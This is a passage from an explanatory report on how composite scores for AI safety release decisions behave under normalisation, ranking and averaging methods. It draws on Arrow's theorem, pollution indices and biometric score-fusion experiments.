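| Median and MAD | 0.50, 0.60 | 1.48, 1.02 | 1.00 | 2.20 |

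The median-based result is surprising, because robust estimates are supposed to resist outliers. On test 2 they do, and D's score of 10 moves the MAD only from 10 to 11. The trouble comes from test 1, where D's unremarkable 75 halves the MAD from 10 to 5. With so few models, an ordinary score can shift a robust estimate a long way. Tanh normalisation with the median and the rescaled MAD also reverses the order, from 0.5017 against 0.5020 to 0.5050 against 0.5034. (Hampel's estimators need far more than four models to work with.)

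Even a mediocre D can put A ahead of B. Under min-max normalisation, if D scored 47 on test 2, only three points below C, and between 70 and 90 on test 1, A would get 0.76 and B 0.75. A developer who wanted to release A could get this result by adding such a model, perhaps an old one, to the reference set, and could do so in good faith.

If one model beats another on every test, it stays ahead under any positive weights, whatever the reference set. The order can reverse only if each model wins on at least one test. For example, Fable 5.1 had a lower success rate for hidden-instruction attacks than Fable 5 (1.0% against 6.5%), but also a lower harmless response rate. If these two models are the whole reference set, min-max normalisation gives each a 1 on the test it wins and a 0 on the other, so both average 0.5 however large the differences are. Adding a hypothetical third model with an attack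 success rate of 53% and a harmless response rate between theirs raises Fable 5's average to 0.95 and leaves Fable 5.1's at 0.50.

Z-scores have another drawback when used for release thresholds. If the developer recalculates the mean and standard deviation with each new model, the average composite score in the reference set is always zero, so a model passes a threshold of 0.5 by being safer than its peers. If all models became more dangerous together, about as many would pass as before.

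It is still normal to score models relative to the others on the list. *TML-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on data science competitions, gives the best model in each setting a 1 and the worst a 0. This does little harm on a leaderboard, whose readers mainly want to know which models are currently ahead, but a release threshold has to mean the same thing next year.

### Compensation

Even with a reference set that never changes, a sum lets a high score on one test make up for a low score on another. Munda and Nardo observe that in an environmental index built this way, clean air can make up for a loss of drinking water. The exchange rate is also constant, so losing the last few points of safety on a test can be offset by the same gain elsewhere as losing the first few.

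*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proves that any weighted average of two or more scores can rank one system above another that does better on a critical test. Suppose the critical test has weight w and all tests run from 0 to 1. A system that gets 0 on the critical test and 1 on everything else averages 1 − w. A system that gets slightly less than 1 − w on every test, including the critical one, has a lower average. With ten equally weighted tests, a model that fails the weapons test completely but gets 1 on the other nine averages 0.90 and ranks above a model that gets 0.89 on all ten. Giving the weapons test half the total weight lowers the failing model's average to 0.50, but it still ranks above a model that gets 0.49 on every test.

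The paper concludes that a score may rank systems that have already met the requirements, but "it should not determine feasibility". *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) takes the same approach in practice. It averages several aspects of reliability into an overall score but leaves safety out and treats any deterioration in it as a hard constraint, because an agent might behave safely 99% of the time and cause a catastrophe in the remaining 1%, which would barely change an average.

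In the example with A and B, a separate minimum score of 65 on test 2 gives the same results with or without D: A fails with 60 and B passes with 72. The drawback is that a model with 64.9 on test 2 and a perfect score on test 1 fails just like a model with 10 on both. Someone also has to justify the 65, but that question concerns only one test, so experts on that test can try to answer it.

### Combining rankings instead of scores

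Perhaps the trouble comes from adding up gaps. A developer could instead rank the models on each test and combine the rankings, which requires no units, ranges or standard deviations and suits ordinal scores such as expert ratings. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that this approach has limits of its own. His theorem is about voters who rank candidates, but tests can play the part of voters and models the part of candidates. It considers five conditions:

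- The method works for every possible combination of rankings.
- It produces a complete ranking without cycles, so that if A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C.
- If every test ranks A above B, so does the overall ranking.
- The overall order of A and B depends only on how each test orders A and B, and not on where any other model stands. (This is the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*.)
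- No single test always decides the result. A test that did would be a "dictator".

With at least three models and two tests, no method satisfies all five conditions. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) restates this result: only dictatorships respect both unanimity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, show what this looks like with real AI results. They used HELM MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects on which 23 language models, now old, have scores for accuracy, running time and length of output. On formal logic, three of the models came out like this:

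| | Accuracy | Time | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| Middle | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Worst | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

Under majority rule, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 by two metrics to one, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 by two to one, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 by two to one, so there is no best model. The researchers searched through sets of three metrics that mixed accuracy with efficiency and found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects.

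Averaging each model's ranks avoids cycles but brings back rank reversal. On world history, Claude 3 Opus was third of 15 models, ahead of Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Adding Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15, dropped Claude 3 Opus below both. The researchers found such reversals in 44 subjects. Welsch remarks in *Constructing Meaningful Sustainability Indices* that the independence condition matters little when the set of things to rank is fixed. But developers keep releasing models, so the set doesn't stay fixed for long.

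Arrow's theorem shows that using only the order of the scores would not solve the problem in general. It does not directly rule out a sum of normalised scores, because a sum also uses the sizes of the gaps between them.

### When rankings do combine well

Arrow's first condition requires a method to handle any rankings. Gordienko and colleagues argue that this is too strict for benchmarks, because real metrics are related to one another in systematic ways. They study three patterns in the rankings, any one of which lets majority rule satisfy all of Arrow's other conditions.

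Rankings are *single-peaked* if we can line up the models so that each metric ranks one model first and, on each side of it, ranks models lower the further away they are. On questions about human ageing, for instance, one version of GPT-4 ranked first on accuracy, GPT-3.5 on time and another version of GPT-4 on length. With this second version of GPT-4 in the middle of the line, the rankings were single-peaked, and it beat each of the other models on two of the three metrics.

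Rankings are *group-separable* if any set of three or more models contains a group that each metric places entirely above or entirely below the rest. This can happen when some models are both less accurate and slower than the others. Rankings are *distance-restricted*, in the strict form that the theorem requires, if any two metrics order at most one pair of models differently. The single-peaked and group-separable results also require an odd number of metrics.

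The researchers tried 83 sets of models with 42 sets of metrics, which makes 3,486 combinations, and counted how often each pattern held in all 57 subjects:

| Pattern | All combinations (3,486) | Accuracy metrics only (415) | Time or length included (3,071) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-peaked | 40.9% | 99.0% | 33.1% |
| Group-separable | 34.7% | 88.0% | 27.5% |
| Distance-restricted | 13.2% | 79.3% | 4.3% |

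At least one pattern held across all 57 subjects in 46.5% of the combinations. This test is strict, because a single failing subject rules out a combination, and majority rule can work without any of the patterns. When each subject was considered separately, majority rule gave a ranking without cycles in 93.65% of cases, compared with 66.64% for random rankings. The figure fell to 80.84% for sets of one accuracy metric and two efficiency metrics.

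These results look better than a release decision could expect, for two reasons. Most of the model sets contained only three to five models, and the patterns became rarer as the sets grew. The accuracy metrics also measured nearly the same thing, differing mainly in how much stray text or formatting they allowed. On OpenML, another collection of benchmark problems, only four of 80 datasets showed one of the patterns, but majority rule still gave a full ranking on 40 of the 80 and a single overall winner on another 21.

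A set of safety tests probably resembles the mixed metrics more than the accuracy ones, because refusing harmful requests tends to conflict with answering benign ones. Majority rule would be of limited use even if it always worked. A and B would tie, because each wins one test. Majority rule also can't show how far apart two models are, and it always puts some model at or near the top, even when none is safe enough to release.

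### Changes of unit and the geometric mean

If rankings contain too little information, a developer needs to know how much more is required. Ebert and Welsch (2004), in *Meaningful environmental indices*, answered this question for pollution indices, and Welsch's later survey sets out the results. Ebert and Welsch call an index *meaningful* if the order it gives does not depend on an arbitrary choice of units.

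Welsch uses Dutch pollution data to illustrate the problem. Between 1980 and 1985, sulphur dioxide fell from 210 to 200 kilograms per hectare and phosphorus rose from 306 to 310 kilotons. The average of the two numbers fell from 258 to 255, so pollution seems to have improved. But scientists can also express the phosphorus as the amount of nitrogen that would do the same damage, which is ten times as much. The average then rises from 1,635 to 1,650, and pollution seems to have got worse.

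Which index avoids this depends on what we may change about each scale without losing information:

| What may change separately for each indicator | Index that gives a stable order |
|---|---|
| Both the zero and the unit | None, except one that follows a single indicator |
| The zero only, with a shared unit | Weighted arithmetic mean |
| The unit only, with a true zero | Weighted geometric mean |

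In the first row, one test is again Arrow's dictator, as the example of A and B shows. If the zero and unit of test 1 are arbitrary, we can turn the scores of 90 and 80 into any other two numbers in the same order, such as 100 and 1. We can do the same on test 2. Our verdict on A and B must therefore also apply to every other pair of models in which one wins test 1 and the other wins test 2, so the same test must decide every such pair. We can't avoid this by calling all these pairs ties, because a model with 95 and 65 would tie with B, as A does, and yet it beats A on both tests.

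Mixing types of scale is also a problem. Welsch notes that a water quality index can't meaningfully combine temperature, which has an arbitrary zero, with the mass of a pollutant, which has a true one. In AI evaluation, hours of human work have a true zero, but *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) observes that the choice of scale is arbitrary for a hidden quantity such as general capability. A composite of a time horizon and a capability index would therefore need a further convention to set how much of one offsets a given amount of the other.

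Normalisation provides such a convention. If a developer switches task lengths from hours to minutes, the range grows by the same factor of 60 as the scores, so the min-max score stays the same. The 40 hours therefore no longer outweigh everything else when they are converted to 2,400 minutes. But the range comes from the reference set, so the score now depends on which models are in that set instead of on the units. Welsch considers such indices inappropriate for comparisons over time for this reason.

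A *geometric mean*, which for two scores is the square root of their product, seems to avoid this problem. In the Dutch data it falls from 253.5 to 249.0 with phosphorus and from 801.6 to 787.4 with nitrogen, so pollution improves either way. Multiplying one indicator by ten multiplies every year's result by the same amount, so the order of the years can't change. The geometric mean also limits how far a high score can make up for a low one. A model with scores of 10 and 90 has an arithmetic mean of 50 but a geometric mean of 30, and if one score halves, the other has to double to keep the geometric mean the same.

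The geometric mean suits quantities that have a true zero, take only positive values, and are best compared by ratio. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs across Benchmarks* (2026) uses it to combine the energy that models consume on seven sets of tasks. Changing the number of questions or attempts on one set multiplies every model's energy on that set by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. A single coding benchmark accounted for 27–36% of the variation between configurations when the raw energies were added up, whereas each set accounted for 9–20% with the geometric mean.

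The geometric mean suits safety scores less well, because a percentage has two possible zeros: no successes or no failures. Suppose A succeeds on 90% and 60% of the items in two tests, and B on 80% and 72%. The geometric mean success rates are 73.5% for A and 75.9% for B, so B ranks as safer. The same results give failure rates of 10% and 40% for A, and 20% and 28% for B. Their geometric means are 20.0% and 23.7%, so A now ranks as safer. The arithmetic mean doesn't have this problem. It ranks B as safer either way, with 76% successes against 75%, or 24% failures against 25%.

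Min-max normalisation also causes a problem for geometric means, because the worst model on any measure gets 0 for it and therefore 0 overall. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026) combines four safety measures across twelve models in this way, and Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, scores 0 overall. Two of the four measures had a correlation of 0.996, so the composite also counts almost the same thing twice. The paper acknowledges both problems and offers the score only as a description. Rank reversal can also still occur when a geometric mean is taken after min-max normalisation. Adding D raises A's score from 0.67 to 0.90 while B's stays at 0.71, so A moves ahead of B. Dividing each test's scores by their maximum, without subtracting the minimum, before taking the geometric mean would keep the order fixed, but a new record score would still move every model relative to a cut-off.

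A stable ranking can still be wrong. Smith (1988), in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, complained that the geometric mean of computer speeds was consistent but "consistently wrong". In one example, processor Y takes 10 seconds on one program and 80 on another. Y has the longest average time of three processors, 38 seconds, when the programs are weighted by how often people run them, yet it has the best geometric mean. Smith advised adding up the times before normalising. *One Mean Can't Rule Them All* (2026) likewise recommends choosing the mean according to the property of interest. For computers, that property is often total time, which is easy to calculate. The counterpart for AI would be something like total expected harm, but developers cannot convert a virology score or a refusal rate into units of harm.

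### Fixed anchors

The best way to prevent rank reversal is to stop taking the constants from the reference set. Dezert and colleagues fix the lowest and highest possible value of each criterion in advance and score each option by its distance from the ideal. Each option's score is then independent of the others, so adding or removing one can't change the order of the rest. If we use 0 and 100 as the anchors for both tests, A gets 0.75 and B gets 0.76, whether or not D is included. A threshold between those two scores would always stop A and pass B.

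This completely solves the problem of the changing reference set, but the exchange rate now depends on the anchors. Suppose test 1 consists of two-option questions, so guessing would earn 50. The developer might reasonably set the lower anchor there, which gives A 0.8 and B 0.6 on test 1. Their averages become 0.70 and 0.66, and A is ahead. Both choices of anchor are defensible, but each gives a different safest model. Welsch makes the general point that outside reference values are always somewhat arbitrary, and Dezert and colleagues call the choice of bounds an open question. They suggest asking experts for the bounds and then checking how much the result changes when the bounds do.

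Anchors also become outdated. The developers of the Beam model replaced their upper reference with stronger models as work progressed, and they warn in their report that composite scores are directly comparable only when they use the same references. A developer who updates an anchor has to rescore the older models and set the threshold again. Even then, the update may have changed the exchange rate and therefore the order of two older models.

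Choosing one exchange rate over another needs a justification. WoW chose its score-conversion curves by how well the results matched human ratings, and then froze them, but people can't rate a model's overall safety just by looking at its output. Munda and Nardo say that only one method gives the weights in a sum a clear meaning. The index builder takes two options that differ on two indicators and adjusts one score until the options seem equally good. For A and B, reviewers would have to decide how many points on test 2 they would give up for one more point on test 1. B comes out ahead if their answer is below 1.2, and A if it is above. With ten tests, they would need nine of these judgements, and the method assumes that the scores contain no uncertainty. Munda and Nardo admit that this is much harder than rating each indicator's importance, which is probably why most people who build indices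 don't do it.

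## Experiments in biometric fusion

Biometrics researchers can decide how many points on one test should equal a point on another by trying different ratios and counting how many people the system misjudges with each, so they don't need a panel of reviewers to choose. Their experiments on *fusion*, the field's word for combining scores, therefore show how well min-max, z-score and tanh normalisation work when the system's answers can be checked.

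### Genuine scores, impostor scores and errors

A matcher compares two samples and gives the pair a score, called a *genuine score* if both samples came from the same person and an *impostor score* if they came from different people. The system accepts every pair that scores at or above a threshold. The *false accept rate* is the share of impostor pairs accepted, and the *false reject rate* is the share of genuine pairs rejected. Raising the threshold lowers the false accept rate and raises the false reject rate. The *equal error rate* is the value of both rates at the threshold where they are equal.

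The equal error rate is a convenient summary, but a system with a rate of 3% would accept three in every hundred impostors at the threshold where the rate is measured, too many for most purposes. Samoska (2006), in *Evaluation and Performance Prediction of Multimodal Biometric Systems*, also warns that the error curves of two systems can cross, so the system with the lower equal error rate may do worse at a strict threshold. Many researchers therefore fix the false accept rate, at 0.1% for example, and compare how many genuine pairs each system accepts.

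In a release decision, a false accept would mean releasing an unsafe model, and a false reject would mean withholding a safe one.

### The 100-user experiment

*Score normalization in multimodal biometric systems* is the best-known comparison of the transforms, and Nandakumar gives its detailed results. The researchers used faces, fingerprints and hand shapes from two databases of 50 users, with five samples of each trait per user. In the first database, the hands came from different people than the faces and fingerprints, so the researchers paired them at random to make "virtual" users. This pairing assumes that a person's hand shape is unrelated to their face or fingerprints.

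Five samples make ten pairs, which gave 1,000 sets of genuine scores and 49,000 sets of impostor scores. The researchers estimated the constants in each formula from one part of the data, tested on the rest, and repeated this with 40 random splits. The table shows the average percentage of genuine cases that the system accepted when the false accept rate was 0.1%.

| Transform | Sum of scores | Highest score | Lowest score |
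|---|---|---|---|
| None, except reversing distances | 98.3 | 46.7 | 83.9 |
| Min-max | 97.8 | 67.0 | 83.9 |
| Z-score | 98.6 | 92.1 | 84.8 |
| Tanh | 98.5 | 86.9 | 85.6 |
| Double sigmoid | 96.5 | 83.7 | 83.1 |
| Median and MAD | 84.5 | 83.7 | 68.8 |
| Estimated probabilities | 95.7 | 93.6 | 83.9 |

The fingerprint matcher, the best of the three, accepted only 83.6% of genuine attempts by itself. Adding up z-scores cut false rejects from 16.4% to 1.4%. The choice between the leading transforms, z-score and tanh normalisation, mattered much less. Their results differed by 0.1 points, while each result varied by about 0.4 points from one random split to another.

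At this false accept rate, adding the raw scores did better than min-max normalisation, so the published conclusion that min-max, z-score and tanh did best isn't quite right. Nandakumar explains that the raw scores happened to be on comparable scales, and warns that adding them would not work for matchers with very different scales.

The implicit weights explain why tanh and the raw sum gave such similar results. Nandakumar had set a larger tanh constant for fingerprints by hand, which made one fingerprint point worth about 0.8 face points or 1.9 hand points. In a raw sum, all three are worth the same. Without the manual adjustment, a fingerprint point would have been worth only 0.08 face points, so the tanh result was partly due to Nandakumar's knowledge that fingerprints deserved more weight.

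Median-based scaling had the opposite problem. Dividing the fingerprint scores by their tiny median absolute deviation gave them so much weight that the other traits hardly counted, and the system did little better than the fingerprint matcher alone.

The last column is a version of separate limits, because the lowest of three scores reaches a threshold only if all three do. With tanh normalisation, this rule rejected 14.4% of genuine cases, compared with 1.5% for the sum. Limits tuned separately for each trait might have done better than one shared limit. Fusion works in biometrics in large part because of compensation. When someone gives a poor sample, such as a smudged fingerprint, a sum lets a clear photograph of the face make up for it.

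### The tests with inserted outliers

The original data contained no outliers, so Nandakumar added some to the fingerprint scores. With min-max normalisation, a single invented score at twice the true maximum reduced the acceptance rate by 3–5 percentage points, with the largest losses at strict thresholds. For z-scores, Nandakumar added a few large values that raised the standard deviation to as much as double its original size, and the system performed better. Results for tanh normalisation with Hampel's estimators hardly changed.

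The change in weights explains the improvement. Doubling the maximum roughly halves the weight of fingerprints under min-max normalisation, and doubling the standard deviation halves it under z-score normalisation. Z-scores had given fingerprints too much weight, so the bad data moved the weights closer to the best ones. An outlier can help or harm, and nobody could tell which without labelled results. Nandakumar advises that min-max or z-scores are good enough if their constants are known in advance, but that a robust method such as tanh is better if the constants have to come from noisy data.

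### Why other experiments rank the transforms differently

*Large Scale Evaluation of Multimodal Biometric Authentication Using State-of-the-Art Systems* (Snelick, Uludag and colleagues, 2005) tested 972 virtual subjects with four commercial matchers for faces and fingerprints. These matchers had equal error rates between 2.16% and 3.96%, and were much more accurate than those in the 100-user experiment. Among the simple transforms, min-max followed by a sum generally did best. The researchers recommended it for open populations, such as airport travellers, about whom the system has no earlier information.

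For a closed population, such as office staff, they preferred a more elaborate transform that bends the min-max scale on either side of the region where genuine and impostor scores overlap. They combined it with separate weights for each user, which a designer can learn only from people who return repeatedly.

However, Snelick and colleagues fitted the constants on the whole database, including the scores they used for testing. This helped min-max normalisation in particular, because no test score could fall outside the minimum and maximum. At a real airport, a new traveller's score might well fall outside that range.

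Samoska applied the same software to two datasets, which helps to separate the effect of the data from that of the method. One dataset came from Michigan State University and matches the description of Nandakumar's first 50 users. The other came from NIST, the US standards institute, and contained scores from two face matchers and two index fingers for 517 people. The next table gives false reject rates for these datasets and for two others that Damer and colleagues used, all with scores combined by a simple sum.

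| Experiment | False accept rate | Min-max | Z-score | Tanh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nandakumar, 100 users | 0.1% | 2.2% | **1.4%** | 1.5% |
| Samoska, Michigan State data | 0.1% | 0.45% | 0.30% | **0.18%** |
| Samoska, NIST data | 0.1% | **0.60%** | 1.66% | 1.21% |
| Damer and colleagues, face and voice, set 1 | 0.01% | 3.50% | **2.50%** | 4.00% |
| Damer and colleagues, face and voice, set 2 | 0.01% | 2.75% | **2.00%** | 2.25% |

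Each of the three transforms performs best in at least one experiment. The results of median-based scaling varied even more in Samoska's tests. With this scaling, the system rejected 16% of genuine pairs in the Michigan State data but only 0.60% in the NIST data, where it tied with min-max.

Some of these differences are probably due to chance. Among 517 people, the difference between min-max and tanh normalisation is about three people. On the Michigan State data, with 500 genuine pairs, it is one or two pairs. *An Evaluation of Score Level Fusion Approaches for Fingerprint and Finger-vein Biometrics* (2018) also ranks tanh normalisation with sum fusion first, with an equal error rate of 0.00010%. At that rate, a test would need about a million genuine pairs to expect one error.

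There are also real reasons for the rankings to differ. None of the transforms accounts for each matcher's accuracy, so a transform does well when its implicit weights happen to suit the matchers. In the 100-user experiment one matcher was much better than the others, while the four commercial matchers were about equally good.

Snelick and Nandakumar also estimated the constants for "tanh" differently, so the name covers different calculations. Ulery, Fellner and colleagues (2006), in *Evaluation of Selected Biometric Fusion Techniques*, say that comparisons of techniques throughout the literature are really comparisons of implementations. They also say that many datasets are too small to measure performance at low false accept rates.

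The best normalisation method depended on the data, and the researchers could tell which it was only because they knew each subject's identity. Tanh's success in biometrics is therefore not a good reason for an AI developer to use it.

### Aligning scores by their error rates

If we have labels, we can use them in the normalisation itself. *Performance-anchored normalisation*, an earlier method from Damer's group, adjusts min-max, tanh or median-based scaling so that each matcher's equal-error threshold gets the same normalised score. Unlike the lowest or highest score in a reference set, this threshold is defined by error rates. But the method aligns only that one point, so equal scores elsewhere on the scale may still correspond to different error rates.

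Damer and colleagues' later method, the *p-score*, tries to align the whole scale. For every possible threshold, it calculates the average of the false accept and false reject rates. This average is 50% at both ends, because accepting everybody gets all the impostors wrong and accepting nobody gets all the genuine people wrong. In between it falls to a minimum, e, at some score m. The normalised score is

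n = (s − m) / (w(1 − 2e))

where w measures how quickly the errors increase as the threshold moves away from m, and can differ above and below it. A p-score of 0 therefore marks the best cut-off for every matcher, and moving the same distance away from it should have a similar effect on accuracy.

On the first set of face and voice scores, the p-score and performance-anchored tanh both reduced false rejects to 1.00%, compared with 2.50% for z-scores. On the second set, the p-score reached 0.50%, compared with 1.25% for anchored tanh and 2.00% for z-scores. These are large relative gains, but every reported false reject rate is a multiple of 0.25%, which suggests only 400 genuine pairs were tested. If so, using the p-score instead of z-scores reduced the number of genuine pairs rejected from ten to four on the first set and from eight to two on the second.

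The researchers also ran the test using labelled data to give each matcher a weight. With one such weighting, min-max, z-score and median-based scaling all rejected 1.00% on the first set and 0.25% on the second, even though median-based scaling had rejected 11.25% and 12.00% without weights. The p-score gave the same 1.00% and 0.25%. Since the three classical methods only shift and stretch the scores, good weights can cancel the differences between them. Tanh stayed at 4.00% and 1.00%, which is hard to explain if the test used the nearly linear version.

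### Extreme-value normalisation

Sharma, Das and Joshi (2015), in *Score Normalization in Multimodal Systems using Generalized Extreme Value Distribution*, start from the observation that when a system compares one sample with thousands of stored records, the genuine score should be at the extreme end of the list. They fit a distribution designed for extremes to a few hundred labelled genuine scores:

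G(s) = exp(−[1 + k(s − μ)/σ]^(−1/k))

In this formula, μ sets the location, σ the scale and k the shape of the tail. The normalised score, G(s), estimates the share of genuine scores at or below s. A normalised score of 0.3 on any matcher means that about 30% of genuine pairs score no higher, which is easier to interpret than a min-max score of 0.3.

With two face algorithms and 3,000 people, this method had an equal error rate of 3.1%, compared with 4.2% for z-scores. The system picked the right person out of the whole database 85.1% of the time with this method, versus 83.2% with z-scores. On a combination of faces and irises, the success rates were 98.0% with this method and 95.7% with z-scores.

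The theory behind the method is weaker than these results. Extreme-value theory describes the largest of many draws from the same distribution, but a genuine score is high because it comes from a different distribution than the impostor scores. The formula is better understood as a flexible curve that happens to fit genuine scores well.

The tanh results in the same experiment are difficult to believe. With the two face algorithms, tanh supposedly reduced the equal error rate to 0.002% but picked the right person only 63% of the time, which is worse than either algorithm alone. Tanh normalisation is nearly linear, so it can do little more than change the weights of the two algorithms. No change of weights should have both effects, so an error in the calculation seems more likely.

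### Likelihood ratios

The best-founded approach asks how much more common a score is among genuine pairs than among impostor pairs. The *likelihood ratio* is

LR(s) = p(s | genuine) / p(s | impostor)

Suppose 4% of genuine pairs and 0.2% of impostor pairs get a given face score. The likelihood ratio is 20, so the score is strong evidence that the person is genuine. If 1% of genuine pairs and 2% of impostor pairs get the person's fingerprint score, the fingerprint ratio is 0.5, which is weak evidence that the person is an impostor. The product of the two ratios is 10. This is the exact likelihood ratio for both scores together if the two matchers' scores are independent among genuine pairs and among impostor pairs.

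Neyman and Pearson showed in 1933 that, for any given false accept rate, accepting the cases with the highest likelihood ratios leads to the fewest false rejects. Their theorem assumes that the true distributions are known, but researchers have to estimate them.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so likelihood-ratio fusion is also a normalisation followed by a sum. Its units, however, have a meaning, because adding 1 to a base-10 logarithm always makes the evidence ten times stronger. An uninformative score, which genuine and impostor pairs are equally likely to get, has no influence because the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0.

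A saturated test can still be informative. In one dataset in *Studies of Biometric Fusion* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2006), 86% of the genuine fingerprint scores are at the maximum. A maximum score is still excellent evidence of a genuine match if impostors rarely get one. Similarly, a safety test on which most safe models score 100% could be very useful if unsafe models reliably scored less.

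Ulery and colleagues ran their study for NIST on police photographs and fingerprints from about 187,000 people, with three face matchers and three fingerprint matchers. Combining a face with one fingerprint reduced false rejects by 64–85% at a false accept rate of 0.01%. Most of the benefit came from genuine people whom one matcher missed and another recognised. These are the main methods they compared:

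| Method | Labelled scores needed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Product of likelihood ratios | Genuine and impostor | Consistently best |
| Logistic regression, which models the ratio directly | Genuine and impostor | Close to the best |
| Product of false accept rates | Impostor only | Close to the best |
| Weighted sum of z-scores, with the best weights | Genuine and impostor, with each pair's scores kept together | Close to the best |
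| Plain sum of z-scores | A few impostor scores | Inconsistent |
| Plain sum of raw scores | None | Often poor, but good for two fingers scored by one matcher |

According to the study's appendix, a plain sum of z-scores is "not generally appropriate", partly because adding a weak matcher to a strong one can reduce accuracy. This conclusion is much less favourable than that of the 100-user experiment and is based on far more data.

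Likelihood-ratio fusion is the best method in theory, but it can do worse than a crude one when there are too few examples to estimate the score distributions. On the Michigan State scores, Samoska's likelihood-ratio method accepted 98.4% of genuine pairs, compared with 99.8% for summing tanh-normalised scores. On the NIST scores, which included more than 20 times as many impostor pairs, it accepted 99.5%, about the same as min-max normalisation at 99.4%.

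### What a release decision has instead

To use these methods for a release decision, a developer would need scores on all the tests for many models known to be safe or unsafe. A typical developer has perhaps a dozen models, none of them labelled as safe or unsafe.

Even perfect labels would not help much with so few models. If we knew that twelve past models were unsafe and that a proposed release threshold would have stopped them all, we could say with 95% confidence only that its false accept rate was below about 22%. To show with the same confidence that the rate was below 0.1%, the figure in the 100-user experiment, we would need about 3,000 unsafe models, and the threshold would have to stop them all. These calculations also treat the models as independent, but many are updated versions of one another. The next model will probably be more capable than any in the sample, whereas the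 people in a biometric test set are much like those in the training set.

AI safety tests also do not all measure the same thing, and a larger sample would not solve this problem. A face matcher and a fingerprint matcher both provide evidence about whether two samples came from the same person. If they disagree, at least one of them is misleading, and adding their scores is a reasonable way to settle the disagreement. But a model can be very good at refusing harmful requests and also very easy to trick with hidden instructions. Both scores can be correct, so averaging them hides the weakness rather than cancelling out an error.

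Compensation makes more sense among tests of the same danger. Three virology exams, for example, are all evidence about whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and an unusually low score on one may be noise. A developer could reasonably combine those three and keep a separate limit for attacks with hidden instructions. The biometric results support adding scores within a group like that, but not across groups.

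Some AI safety decisions closely resemble biometric matching. A classifier that blocks harmful requests makes a yes-or-no decision about each request, and people can label thousands of requests as harmful or benign. A developer with several such classifiers can measure their false accept and false reject rates, estimate likelihood ratios and choose a threshold, much as Ulery and colleagues did. This would improve the model's safeguards, but it would give an error rate for requests, not for release decisions.

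One way to get labels for whole models is to make unsafe models on purpose. Developers already train variants that refuse less, such as the one Anthropic used in its simulated influence campaign. The product of false accept rates could be useful here because it needs only impostor scores. With a few hundred deliberately unsafe variants, a developer could convert each test score into the share of unsafe models that would do at least as well, without having to prove that any model was safe. The main weakness is that the variants would be unsafe in ways the developer had thought of. A low false accept rate might therefore not hold for other unsafe models, just as a biometric system's rate measured only against cheap masks might not hold for better ones.

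Evaluators could also run controlled trials in which people attempt a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task, some with the model and some without. The results could show whether the model helps substantially, and logistic regression could then estimate how well cheaper tests predict that result. Such trials are slow and expensive, so they would supply few labels, and each set of labels would cover only one danger.

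Records of real misuse would be the most direct evidence, but they are less complete than biometric data. A biometrics researcher knows whether the system was right to reject somebody, but if a developer withholds a model, nobody finds out what its release would have caused. If the developer releases it with strong safeguards and nothing goes wrong, the model may have been harmless or the safeguards may have worked. Serious harm may also take years to appear, or may never be traced to the model.

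All these labels would contain mistakes. Ulery and colleagues found 33 labelling problems among 64,867 people, mostly records filed under the wrong person. Even with this error rate of 0.05%, they couldn't reliably measure very low false reject rates. Judgements about AI models are far less certain, as the chemistry experts' conflicting ratings of Mythos 5.1 showed.

Finally, even with good likelihood ratios, the developer would still have to choose a threshold. Suppose one candidate model in ten is unsafe and releasing an unsafe model is 1,000 times as bad as withholding a safe one. The odds that a model is safe are 9 to 1 before testing and need to be at least 1,000 to 1 for release, so its test results must be at least 111 times as likely from a safe model as from an unsafe one. If releasing an unsafe model is a million times as bad, the figure rises to about 111,000. Methods from biometrics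 can be used to calculate such a threshold, but not to decide how much worse one error is than the other.

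## Recalculations of AI benchmark tables

Without a list of models known to be safe or unsafe, nobody can count how often a composite score leads to the wrong release decision. But anyone can score a table of AI test results by several methods and compare the outcomes. Researchers who do this mostly find that the ranking of the models barely changes. However, a model can keep its rank and still cross a release threshold, so a stable ranking doesn't show that release decisions would stay the same.

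### How far models move in a ranking

*ScoringBench* (Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel, 2026) has the largest comparison of z-scores with ranks. It tested 51 models that predict numbers from tables of data, such as house prices, on 101 datasets. For each measure of accuracy, it ranked the models once by their average z-score across the datasets and once by their average rank. Over 44 measures, the correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.97, where 1 means an identical order. It was 0.99 for the measure behind the main leaderboard and 0.81 for a measure of whether the models' stated uncertainty was realistic.

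A correlation of 0.97 allows more movement than most readers would guess. If n models have no ties and the two rankings have a correlation of ρ, the typical (root-mean-square) change in a model's position is

√((1 − ρ)(n² − 1)/6)

With 51 models, a rank correlation of 0.97 means a typical shift of 3.6 places, and 0.81 means 9 places. The correlation would also be 0.97 if one model fell 25 places, the 25 models below it each moved up by one and nothing else changed, so a high correlation does not rule out a large change for a single model.

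ScoringBench probably makes the methods look more interchangeable than they would be for a release decision. Each of its rankings averages one measure over 101 datasets, so an odd result on one dataset has little effect. A composite safety score might combine ten tests, each measuring something different.

The choice of what to measure can matter far more than how the results are combined. Landsgesell and colleagues cite an experiment by Merkle and Steyvers in which two standard ways of scoring probability forecasts produced rankings that correlated at only 0.15.

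*DashArena* (2026) ranks eight language models by how well they build interactive data dashboards, using a judge that picks the better of two dashboards. Three ways of turning those preferences into a ranking gave the same order. The choice of tasks made more difference. On average, rankings based on a random 25 of the 120 tasks put about 2.7 of the 28 pairs of models in a different order from the full ranking, while rankings based on 100 tasks did so for fewer than one pair. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), which combines forecasts about new companies, the choice of ranking method also made little difference, as z-scores and three methods based on ranks or wins gave much the same results.

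### What sets the scale

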